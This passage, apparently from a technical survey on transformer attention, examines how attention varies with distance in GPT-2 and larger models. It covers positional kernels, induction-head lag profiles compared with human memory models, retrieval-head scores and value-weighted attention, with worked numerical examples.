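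However, one large peak can produce a correlation this high even if the profiles differ elsewhere. Suppose one profile is 0.55 at the last position and 0.05 at each of the other nine. Another is 0.60 at the last position, 0.08 at the first and 0.04 at each of the rest. Their correlation is 0.997, although only the second is higher at the first position than at the middle ones. The measurements also describe whole layers, so scrambling may change individual heads in ways that cancel out.

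Importance still fell with distance at different rates for different words. In most layers of all four models, function words, such as "the" and "of", had more of their importance at recent positions than content words did. A single curve for all words averages over this difference.

### Position and content in GPT-2's first layer

In the first layer of GPT-2, we can separate position from content using the weights alone. The four-term expansion of the logit for models with absolute positions left out two details of GPT-2: it normalizes each vector before the attention layer, and it adds a fixed bias vector to every query. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* includes both and obtains six terms:

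$$s_{ij} = \frac{c_i^\top M c_j + p_i^\top M p_j + c_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M c_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top c_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

As before, $c$ is a token vector, $p$ is a position vector and $M$ combines the query and key matrices. The normalization divides the vector at position $i$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The vector $b$ is the query bias multiplied by the key matrix and scaled like $M$. GPT-2 also adds a bias to its keys, but this adds the same amount to all of a query's logits, so the softmax cancels it.

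| Term | What it depends on | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| $c_i^\top M c_j$ | Both tokens | Head 7 favors common word pairs, head 1 favors repeated tokens |
| $p_i^\top M p_j$ | Both positions | Wavy, and high near the query |
| $c_i^\top M p_j$ and $p_i^\top M c_j$ | One token and one position | Small effect on the weights |
| $b^\top c_j$ | The key's token | Several heads favor rare tokens |
| $b^\top p_j$ | The key's position | Rises almost linearly through the text |

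The last term explains much of the bias toward close tokens. If it rises by $g$ per position, a key at offset Δ receives $g(i-\Delta) = gi - g\Delta$. Because $gi$ is the same for all of the query's keys, the softmax cancels it and leaves $-g\Delta$. This is a linear penalty on distance like ALiBi's, except that GPT-2 learned it. The wavy term also raises the logits of nearby keys.

An independent analysis, *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, also found one linear function of position and a set of periodic ones. The periodic functions repeat every 512 tokens, which is half the context window. Some of them behave quite differently within about 10 tokens of the start of the text.

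The weight-based analysis checked the prediction by measuring attention from position 500 in web text. The two position-only terms predicted head 7's pattern well but failed to predict head 1's, where the comparison between tokens dominates. Before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, that comparison reaches 127 in head 1, with the highest values for identical tokens, while the wavy position term spans only about 40.

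The mixed term $c_i^\top M p_j$ could give each query word its own distance curve. However, subtracting each term from the logits in turn showed that the mixed terms had relatively little effect on the attention weights, so it is reasonable to use one curve for a whole head.

### Three shapes of kernel

The normalization still mixes position and content slightly, because $\sigma_j$ depends on both. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses an approximation to extract a clean distance curve for each first-layer head of GPT-2 small:

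1. Fix a query at position $n$.
2. Calculate a content part for each key, as if its token were at position $n$.
3. Calculate a positional part from the difference between the key's position vector and the one at position $n$, using a typical value for the normalization.
4. Take the dot product of the query with each positional part and apply the softmax.

The result, $\pi_j$, is the attention the head would give position $j$ if every token were the same. (Gibson calls this the positional kernel, but it is the softmax of the positional kernel as defined earlier.) Content then multiplies these weights by a factor $g(x_j)$ for each token:

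$$A_{nj} \approx \frac{\pi_j\, g(x_j)}{\sum_m \pi_m\, g(x_m)}$$

For the six heads that Gibson studied most closely, the approximation typically misplaced about 5% of the attention. The curves depended only weakly on the query token and kept roughly the same shape when the query moved.

Gibson found three shapes of curve. Informal analyses of the same layer have assigned the heads to groups and proposed a role for each:

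| Shape | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Local, mostly the last 5 tokens | 3, 4, 7 | Joining word pieces and recognizing short phrases |
| Slow decay, over about 50 tokens | 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Summarizing local context |
| Slow decay | 1 | Finding nearby copies of the current token |
| Nearly uniform | 5 | Finding copies anywhere in the text |
| Nearly uniform | 11 | Unknown |

Head 1 has a curve similar to those of the summarizing heads but a different function, so the shape of a kernel doesn't determine what a head does. The local heads are also not clearly a single group. The weight-based analysis scored how well each head's token comparison predicts common word pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored highest, at 0.88, as its proposed role would suggest. But heads 11, 6 and 0 (0.81, 0.79 and 0.73) scored higher than heads 4 and 3 (0.69 and 0.63).

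Kernels can also help identify heads that search by content. Informal estimates of kernels in deeper layers average each head's keys at each position over about 500 texts, assuming that the average content is the same at every position. By this method, three known induction heads in layer 5 have nearly uniform kernels. If their attention falls with distance in natural text, a likely reason is that repeated words tend to be close together.

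### Evidence that some heads summarize

If a head averages over many tokens and content matters little, the sum in the denominator of Gibson's formula should hardly change from one text to another. Treating the tokens as independent draws from the same distribution, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j \pi_j\, g(x_j)\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(g)\sum_j \pi_j^2$$

For an even average over $m$ tokens, $\sum_j \pi_j^2 = 1/m$, so we can treat $1/\sum_j \pi_j^2$ as the effective number of tokens in the average.

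Gibson found that the denominators of the six summarizing heads were moderately stable. He fixed them at their values from a single "calibration text", which turned the heads' combined output into a weighted sum of contributions from individual tokens. He then used the model's weights to find neurons in the same layer's MLP (the feed-forward network after the attention heads) that respond strongly to this sum.

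One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "BBC" and "Melbourne" raise its input, while "favor", "Texas" and "gotten" lower it. The neuron did not activate on the calibration text, so no one could have inferred its role from that text.

Across 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual contributions to these neurons was 0.95. This is good evidence for the summary explanation, because the prediction uses only which tokens are nearby and roughly how far back they are. The prediction is less accurate for text with an unusual share of very common words, and it underestimated the contributions on a passage from the Bible. Gibson also put "the" at the query position in every test, so the accuracy for other query words is less certain.

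### Decay length and effective window

The local and slowly decaying heads differ mainly in how quickly their kernels fall. If a head's weights are proportional to $e^{-\Delta/L}$, we can call $L$ its decay length. In a long text, the share of attention on the nearest $k$ tokens, including the current one, is

$$1 - e^{-k/L}$$

This gives 63% within $L$ tokens, 86% within $2L$ and 95% within $3L$. The table below shows three examples for a query at the end of a 1,024-token text.

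| Decay length | Within $L$ tokens | Within $3L$ tokens | Within 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 63% | 95% | 63% |
| 500 | 73% | 100% | 11% |

The last row differs because the text is only about twice as long as the decay length. A head with a decay length of 500 would look nearly flat in a plot of the last 50 tokens, since its weights fall by less than 10% over that range.

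A phrase like "decay over about 50 tokens" is ambiguous. If it means $L$ is 50, the head still gives 37% of its attention to tokens more than 50 back. If it means 95% of the attention lies within 50 tokens, $L$ is only about 17. The effective number of tokens in the average is roughly $2L$, which is 100 in the first case and 33 in the second.

A linear penalty of $m$ per token gives a decay length of $L = 1/m$, so we can calculate an ALiBi head's decay length from its slope. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) compared such heads in a two-layer model. Heads with steeper slopes attended more strongly between verbs and their arguments, which are usually close together. For words that refer to the same thing, which tend to be further apart, the strongest head in the second layer had a slope of 1/16, which gives a decay length of 16 tokens.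 These heads combine a built-in preference for recent tokens with a search by content, and the slope affects which relationships they can detect.

A logarithmic penalty, like one of those proposed in *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (2025), makes attention fall as a power law, which has no decay length. If weights are proportional to $1/\Delta$, half of the attention falls on the nearest 24 tokens in a 1,024-token context but on the nearest 96 in a 16,384-token context. This window keeps growing with the context, whereas an exponential's window eventually stops growing. To tell the two apart, we can plot the logarithm of the weight against the offset and against the logarithm of the offset. An exponential is a straight line in the first plot, and a power law is a straight line in the second.

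### Smooth averages of peaked heads

A smooth decline in the average across heads may not describe any individual head. Suppose a layer has 15 heads, each of which puts 0.9 of its attention on one offset and the rest on the first token. Eight attend to offset 1, four to offset 2, two to offset 3 and one to offset 4. Leaving out the first token, their average weights at these offsets are 0.48, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06. The average falls exponentially, halving with every step, even though each head attends to only one of these offsets.

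*Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attention averaged over all heads in Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B was highest at the current token and its near neighbors, and describes this as a strong recency bias. The average is enough for the paper's practical purpose of deciding which tokens to keep in fast memory. But in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues found far fewer heads that attend strongly to offsets 3 and 4 than to offset 1. That difference alone could account for much of the decline in the average.

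Averaging heads with different decay lengths also creates a misleading curve. *Physics of Language Models* found that heads in its models operate at several distance scales. Their average would fall quickly at first and then slowly, so no single decay length would fit it. Fitting a decay length to each head separately and reporting the distribution of lengths is therefore better.

### When a component favors distant tokens

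Rising curves are easiest to interpret in parts of a head. For example, the query subcomponent q:316 and the punctuation subcomponent k:119 interact most strongly at larger offsets. Braun and colleagues note that if the punctuation is too close, the interaction may be too weak to contribute to the logit. In effect, the pair has a minimum distance below which it matters little whether a token is a comma.

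The whole head can still favor nearby tokens. Suppose one pair of subcomponents adds 4 to the logit of any token at offset 2 and nothing at offset 20. A second pair responds only to commas, adding 0 at offset 2 and 3 at offset 20. An ordinary token's logit then falls from 4 to 0 between offsets 2 and 20, while a comma's falls only from 4 to 3. The rising component appears as a slower decline for commas, which we would miss if we averaged over all tokens but could see in separate profiles for punctuation and other keys.

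With RoPE, a rise can't continue indefinitely. A wave with frequency $\theta$ rises for at most half a cycle, or $\pi/\theta$ tokens. To rise across the whole 512-token context of Braun and colleagues' model, a single wave would need a frequency below about 0.006 radians per token, and it would still fall again in a long enough text.

When a whole head's attention weights rise with distance, the first thing to rule out is an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that in layers 4 to 11, the positional part of the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The positional part of keys at other positions tends to point the opposite way. Since GPT-2 adds this bias to every query, the first token gets a higher logit regardless of the query's content.

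A related effect occurs in GPT-2's first layer, where the first position vector has an unusually large variance. According to the weight-based analysis, the first token's logit would be negative without normalization. Dividing it by a large standard deviation brings it close to zero, above the logits of other early tokens. In long contexts, the linear term can raise the logits of recent tokens above it, so the same head may have a sink in short texts and none in long ones. If a rise disappears when we exclude the first token, or depends on text length in this way, it is not evidence of a preference for distant tokens.

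## How should distance be measured when a head searches by content?

An induction head has no fixed offset, so plotting its attention against the offset hides what it does. It helps to measure distance from the match instead. If the query is at position $i$ and the same token occurred earlier at position $m$, a key at position $j$ has a lag of

$$\ell = j - m$$

The tokens just before and just after the earlier occurrence are at lags −1 and +1. If $r = i - m$ is the distance between the two occurrences, a key at lag $\ell$ has offset $\Delta = r - \ell$, so the offset for a given lag changes with $r$.

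Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on lag +1 for each of five queries:

| Distance between occurrences | Offset of the attended token | Lag of the attended token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | +1 |
| 37 | 36 | +1 |
| 64 | 63 | +1 |
| 120 | 119 | +1 |
| 200 | 199 | +1 |

The profile has five bumps of 0.16 when averaged by offset, but one peak of 0.8 at lag +1 when averaged by lag. With 100 queries whose repeat distances all differ, each bump would shrink to 0.008, while the peak would stay at 0.8.

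Head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small is a real example. It had the longest mean attention distance in Vig and Belinkov's study, although its attention was sharply focused. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues found in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) that it also matches the induction pattern better than any other head in the model. In the second copy of a repeated sequence, it attends mostly to lag +1. During the first copy, when there is nothing to match, it attends mostly to the first token.

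### A lag profile from repeated random tokens

Ji-An and colleagues calculated lag profiles in four steps:

1. Put 100 common tokens in random order.
2. Build a prompt from a special end-of-text token followed by two copies of this sequence.
3. For each token in the second copy, record the head's attention logits for the tokens around its first occurrence.
4. Average the logits at each lag from −5 to +5.

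With $N$ tokens in each copy, the average is

$$\bar{s}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N-2|\ell|}\sum_{t=|\ell|+1}^{N-|\ell|} s_{t+N,\;t+\ell}$$

The limits of the sum ensure that every key lies in the first copy. Each token occurs only once per copy, so there is only one earlier occurrence to measure from, whereas a word such as "the" may have dozens in natural text.

With a single $N$, this recipe can make a head that attends to a fixed offset look like an induction head. Every token repeats after exactly $N$ positions, so the lag is $N - \Delta$, and the lag profile is the offset profile reversed and shifted. In a prompt with two copies of 100 tokens, for example, a head that always attended to offset 99 would peak at lag +1, as an induction head does. Repeating the measurement with a different $N$ exposes the fixed-offset head, because its peak moves away from lag +1. A general preference for recent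 tokens also makes the profile rise towards large positive lags, because the end of the first copy is closest to the query.

### The conditional response probability

Psychologists developed lag curves to study free recall, a task in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. The conditional response probability is the chance that a person who has just recalled the word at position $m$ in the list next recalls the word at position $m+\ell$:

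$$\mathrm{CRP}(\ell) = P(\text{next word is from } m+\ell \mid \text{last word was from } m)$$

Human curves typically show temporal contiguity and forward asymmetry. Temporal contiguity means that after recalling one word, people tend to recall another they studied close to it in time. Forward asymmetry means that they more often move to a later word than to an earlier one.

Ji-An and colleagues found both features in the logits of GPT-2's induction heads. The average logit was higher within two lags of the match than four or more lags away, and higher at positive lags than at negative ones. They then compared the heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential mathematical model of human recall. CMR assumes that a slowly changing context accompanies the words as a person studies them. In its simplest form,

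$$t_n = \rho\, t_{n-1} + \beta f_n, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$$

where $f_n$ represents the $n$th word, $t_n$ is the context after it, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the context changes. The model links each word to the context just before it. Recalling a word then brings back a mixture of the word's own trace and the context that preceded it, and the next word recalled is likely to be one whose context overlaps with this mixture. For $\beta = 0.7$, the overlaps are:

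| Lag | Overlap with the word's own trace | Overlap with the preceding context |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| +1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| +2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| +3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The second source of overlap is symmetric and produces contiguity. The first produces the asymmetry, because a word enters the context only after the person studies it, so it can be part of the context only for later words. If $\beta$ is 1 and recall uses only the word's own trace, the model recalls the list strictly in order.

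Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR's equations resemble a two-layer attention circuit without a softmax. The first head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the second head attends to the position after it. The usual account of induction instead starts with a previous-token head. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between the main previous-token head and three induction heads supports this account.

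An imprecise previous-token head could produce a similar curve. Suppose it puts 0.7 of its attention on offset 1 and 0.2 on offset 2. The token after "Marie" then carries a strong record of "Marie", and the next token a weaker one. An induction head that searches for this record will have its highest logit at lag +1 and a lower one at lag +2. Tokens before "Marie" cannot carry the record, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. A gradual, forward-leaning lag curve is therefore not evidence for CMR's mechanism in particular.

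### How well does the memory model fit?

Ji-An and colleagues fitted a CMR curve to each head's lag profile and divided the squared error by the profile's variance. Across 12 models, including Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, the average error for the strongest induction heads was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how many heads they included. Gaussian curves with the same number of parameters had errors of about 1.

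The comparison with Gaussians is weaker than it appears. If the scaling uses the variance across lags, a flat line at the profile's mean would also have an error of 1. A narrow Gaussian centered on lag +1 should fit a single spike far better than that, so the fitting procedure may have failed. A good CMR fit also doesn't show that a head performs induction, because CMR can fit other heads, such as one that attends to the earlier copy of the current token and so peaks at lag 0.

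Removing the 10% of heads that best fit CMR made most of the tested models worse at using earlier text to predict later tokens than removing the same number of random heads did. This is some evidence that the heads contribute to that ability, but Ji-An and colleagues caution that some other property of these heads could be responsible, and that other heads may compensate for the missing ones.

Plotting logits also makes the heads look more human-like than plotting attention weights would. Suppose a head's logits are 4 at lag −1, 8 at lag +1 and 5 at lag +2, with 97 other tokens at 0. The logit at lag −1 is half the logit at lag +1. After the softmax, the weights at the three lags are 0.02, 0.91 and 0.05, so the contiguity effect almost disappears. The weights are the fairer comparison because the human curve shows probabilities.

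### How lag profiles develop in training

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch and measured lag profiles during training. They used two copies of 500 random tokens and averaged over ten orderings. They counted a head as an induction head if its profile between lags −10 and +10 was highest at +1.

That rule is lenient, since about seven of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would meet it by chance (one in 21). Four heads met it before any training, and 20 did after 4,000 steps on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The average induction score, which measures the share of attention on lag +1, is a better guide. The next table gives this score for GPT-2 small on Wikitext-103 and on two samples of web text from the FineWeb dataset.

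| Training data | Before training | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| FineWeb, 1 billion tokens | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| FineWeb, 10 billion tokens | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Evenly spread attention would give a score of about 0.0007. The heads trained on Wikitext ended at only about three times this score, while those trained on the larger FineWeb sample reached about 70 times it.

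To measure how far the contiguity effect extends, Mistry and colleagues subtracted the general preference for recent tokens and fitted an exponential $ae^{-\ell/\tau}$ to the positive lags. Most decay lengths $\tau$ were between 2 and 4 lags. The negative lags showed no gradual decline. They fitted these curves only to the Wikitext models, whose induction heads were by far the weakest. Profiles from the FineWeb models were more complicated.

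Doubling the scale of the position vectors raised the average induction score from 0.0024 to 0.0055 on Wikitext-103, but perplexity stayed at 19.8. Two models can therefore predict text equally well and have different lag profiles.

The same approach works for a model's output. Mistry and colleagues showed each model 500 random tokens, repeated the middle one, and recorded the probability the model gave each token in the list of coming next. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. Removing the heads with induction scores above 0.01, about 5% of the total, eliminated this peak. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

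### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated the output test on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaging over 5,000 random orderings of 500 common words.

Five of the eight models had a clear peak at lag +1: both versions of Qwen and Gemma, and the instruction-tuned Mistral. The base version of Mistral peaked at lag 0, so it tended to repeat the current word. Both versions of Llama had nearly flat curves. Probabilities at other lags were close to a common baseline, apart from a slight rise for the most recent words in some models.

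Bajaj and colleagues then removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores or, as a control, 100 random heads from outside the top 300. The table shows the probability of the word at lag +1. (For the instruction-tuned models, the first column of numbers is the probability after removing one random head.)

| Model | Intact or nearly intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
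|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

In the five models with a clear peak, removing induction heads cut the probability by at least two-thirds. Removing random heads raised it in every model except base Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the random heads normally reduce the tendency to continue the sequence. In base Gemma, removing random heads lowered the probability nearly as much as removing induction heads, so the effect in that model is not specific to induction.

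There are two reasons for caution about the details. First, the average induction score was about 0.5 in Mistral, with little variation between heads. Taken literally, a typical head gives half its attention to lag +1, which is hard to reconcile with how common attention sinks are. The ranking seems to capture something, since removing the top heads had a distinct effect, but the scores may not be reliable. Second, removing 150 and 250 random heads gave identical probabilities, to five decimal places, in three of the base models, which would be surprising if the larger ablation really removed more heads.

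Most of the probabilities in the table are tiny because one repeated word is weak evidence that a whole list is about to repeat. A second experiment made the task explicit with a prompt containing ten lists of 14 letters. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to reproduce the tenth in order. Only Llama and Qwen learned the task reliably. The table gives the probability that the instruction-tuned versions followed one letter with the next letter in the list.

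| Heads removed | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 50 induction heads | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 50 random heads | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100 induction heads | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 100 random heads | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 heads damages the models only if those heads are induction heads, but removing 100 makes the models fail whether or not they are. A model with a flat lag curve in one test can still be able to continue a sequence. Llama's lag curve had almost no peak after a single repeated word, but Llama reproduced lists almost perfectly when the prompt called for it.

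### Do models recall like people?

Comparing attention with human memory gives researchers a useful way to plot attention, but the evidence for a shared mechanism is weak. According to Bajaj and colleagues, people are most likely to move to lag +1, then −1, +2, −2 and +3. The models strongly favor +1, with occasional increases at lag 0 and for the most recent words. This pattern is closer to reciting a list in order than to remembering roughly when a word appeared.

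Contiguity in people and models also differs in range. Mistry and colleagues note that human contiguity appears across a wide range of time scales, while most of their heads' profiles decayed within a few tokens. Ji-An and colleagues found close fits but measured only lags from −5 to +5, so we can't tell whether the similarity extends further. People also receive instructions in recall experiments, whereas the models received none in the output test with 500 words.

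### Scoring retrieval heads

Lag works as a distance measure when the current token has an earlier copy. A retrieval head may have to find a fact from a question worded differently, so Wu and colleagues defined a head's retrieval score as the share of a hidden sentence (the "needle") that it copies. They placed the needle at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. With three sets of needles, they ran about 600 tests per model.

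A needle at depth $d$ (0 at the start of the text and 1 at the end) in a text of $L$ tokens is about $(1-d)L$ tokens from the question. The tests therefore cover offsets from almost zero to about 50,000, but averaging the results into one score discards the distances. A head that copies half of every needle gets the same score, 0.5, as a head that copies the nearer half of the needles perfectly and misses the rest. Plotting the score against the offset would distinguish them. Ideally, the curve would be flat, because a good retrieval head finds the needle wherever it is.

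The score can also reflect induction. Once the model has written the needle's first token, the next token to copy is at lag +1 from that token's earlier occurrence. An ordinary induction head could therefore copy the other nine tokens of a ten-token needle and score 0.9 without using the question, although finding the first token requires a different kind of search.

Other scores do not depend on exact copying. *DySCO* (2026) scores heads by how much attention they direct from a question to the relevant part of the context in realistic tasks. It uses this method because the heads identified are useful across many subjects and reasoning tasks.

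### Why low rotary frequencies suit retrieval

In a RoPE model, the curve is flat only if the match between query and key survives rotation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, argue that long-range retrieval therefore depends mainly on slow waves, as content matching does in Gemma 7B. The table shows the height of a single wave that starts at 1.

| Frequency (radians per token) | Offset 100 | Offset 1,000 | Offset 10,000 | Offset 30,000 |
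|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.54 | −0.99 |
| 0.0000025 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

The second and third rows are close to the slowest waves for RoPE bases of 10,000 and 500,000, respectively. A match that raises the logit nearby can lower it at 30,000 tokens with the smaller base, but its effect hardly changes over that distance with the larger one. So a retrieval head's profile can be flat over one range and fall over a longer one.

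Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a retrieval head's tokens can be selected without using position. For each head, they trained a small projection to imitate the head's normal attention by reducing the queries and keys to 16 dimensions before RoPE rotates them. The projection reached over 90% recall. In one layer of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the selected tokens held over 93% of the retrieval heads' attention in 64,000-token texts. Since the projection has no direct access to the offset, content must account for most of the selection, although the vectors can still include some position information from earlier layers.

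### How many retrieval heads are there?

The number of heads that count as retrieval heads depends on the criterion. Wu and colleagues counted heads that scored at least 0.1, which were about 3% to 6% of heads in models from 2023 and early 2024. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the threshold as an adjustable setting, so there is no natural boundary between retrieval heads and the rest.

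*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) avoids a threshold by counting how many heads account for half of the total positive score. In models that process both text and images, 4.4% to 10.2% of heads did, depending on the model and task. Zhou and colleagues kept the full context for 15% of heads, but they chose that figure as a budget. The other 85% could read only the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192.

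On a benchmark with 64,000-token texts, the original model scored 86.2 and the reduced version 85.5. The reduced version had some additional training, but an older method with the same budget and no retraining scored 85.1. Most heads evidently don't need distant tokens for these tasks.

The percentage of heads that are retrieval heads can also mislead when models have different numbers of heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size with different numbers of heads. Those with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others and were better at retrieval over long contexts. For example, 20 retrieval heads would be 2% of the heads in a model with 1,000 heads, but 8% in a model with 250.

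### Are they the same heads every time?

Zhou and colleagues describe retrieval behavior as highly stable and largely independent of the input. They identify the heads from a single long text with the same passage at the beginning and the end, by measuring the attention from the second copy to the first:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{i\in P_2}\sum_{j\in P_1} A_{ij}$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the positions of the two copies. This is fast, but it tests only one distance and gives a high score to any head that attends to the earlier passage, including ordinary induction heads.

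Other results suggest that only the strongest heads are so consistent. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B that copied at least one needle token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain words or contexts. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, the top heads differed between short and long contexts, especially when the needle was an image. The paper suggests that longer contexts may require information that has passed through more layers. If a head ranks highly only in short contexts, its score may well fall with distance.

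Further training seems to change the heads less. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the head scores of base models and those of versions trained further. The 2026 study of images found that adding vision to Qwen3-8B preserved most of its text retrieval heads.

Even a consistent retrieval head can have very different attention patterns for different queries. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a hidden fact, the only kind of search a needle test covers, two tokens received 96.6% of the attention. When the query was "Galápagos" in a long passage, attention spread over many related words, and about 8,000 tokens were needed to account for 90% of it.

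### Failed matching or competition?

If a retrieval head gives less attention to a needle further away, either the match has become weaker or other tokens have drawn attention away. For a needle that is a single token with weight $A$ and logit $s$, the two possibilities correspond to two terms:

$$\log\frac{A}{1-A} = s - \log\sum_{\text{other tokens } m} e^{s_m}$$

A failed match lowers the first term, while competition raises the sum in the second. Three different changes can reduce the weight by the same amount:

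| Situation | Needle's logit | Other tokens | Needle's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle nearby | 10 | 1,000 with a logit of 0 | 0.96 |
| Weaker match | 7.7 | 1,000 with a logit of 0 | 0.69 |
| Longer text | 10 | 10,000 with a logit of 0 | 0.69 |
| Similar passage elsewhere | 10 | 1,000 with a logit of 0, one with 9.1 | 0.69 |

The needle still receives the most attention in all four cases, so the retrieval score would not change. Dilution by many irrelevant tokens cannot lower that score by itself, because no single one of them receives more attention than the needle. A score that falls with distance therefore suggests that the needle matches less well or that another token matches strongly.

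To separate the causes, we can first move the needle while keeping the text length fixed, which changes the distance but not the number of competitors. Then we can keep the needle at a fixed distance from the question and add irrelevant text before the needle, which changes only the competition. In both cases, we should compare the needle's logit with the average logit of the same filler tokens.

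If the match does weaken, RoPE's rotation may be the cause, or the query and key may have changed because earlier layers processed a different context. We can check by taking the query and key vectors from the distant case, before rotation, and recalculating their logit at the shorter offset. If the logit recovers, the rotation weakened the match. If it stays low, the change in the vectors did.

Checking where the attention went also helps. When models in Wu and colleagues' tests invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as heads often do when they find no match. When the models answered from the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, which suggests that it competed with the right one for attention.

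## Does more attention at a distance mean more influence from that distance?

A head can attend strongly to a token that barely affects the model's prediction. The token's value vector may be short, so the head copies little from it even with a large attention weight. The vectors the head copies from two tokens may also cancel, and later layers may not use what the head adds.

Influence can also come from tokens further back than the ones a head attends to. Luger and colleagues studied a text about Zambia in which an early head copied information about the country to the position of an unrelated "a", and a later head attended to that "a". The later head's distance profile includes only the distance to the "a", although the information came from earlier words.

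### A distant token that contributes more

Let $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$ be the transformed value vector of token $j$, which the head would add to the residual stream if it gave that token all its attention. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the token at offset 1, 5% to the token at offset 30 and the other 55% to the first token, which acts as a sink. The last column of the table gives each token's contribution to the output logit of the correct next word, the number that the model converts into that word's probability.

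| Token | Weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Weight × length | Cosine with the answer's direction | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Offset 30 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| First token | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.00 |

The answer's direction is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's output logit, scaled to length 1. The token at offset 30 receives an eighth as much attention as the token at offset 1, but it contributes ten times as much to the answer. Both the length and the direction of the tokens' vectors affect how much they contribute. If the two vectors were equally long, the tokens would contribute the same amount.

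*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. The paper also reports that tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors.

### Value-weighted profiles

The "weight × length" column is the measure that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed as a replacement for plain attention weights. It goes one step further than the correction by Elhage and colleagues, because the length is taken after the output matrix $W_O$, which can stretch or shrink a value vector. Averaging along the diagonals gives a value-weighted profile:

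$$\bar{V}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}\,\big\|f(x_{i-\Delta})\big\|$$

We multiply each column of the attention matrix by the length of the corresponding token's vector. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses the same adjusted matrix as input for detecting false statements in generated text.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. In a typical head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean. For offset 30 to contribute more than offset 1 in the example, its vector has to be more than eight times as long. That is possible in BERT's most variable head, where lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, but it would be unusual in other heads.

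The correction mattered most for tokens that attract attention whatever the text is about. The table gives the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector.

| Type of token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator at the end of each passage | −0.69 |
| Special token at the start | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

BERT's heads attended heavily to the separator token but took little from it. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relationship with word frequency (0.06).

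These correlations suggest when a value-weighted profile will differ from an ordinary one. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance:

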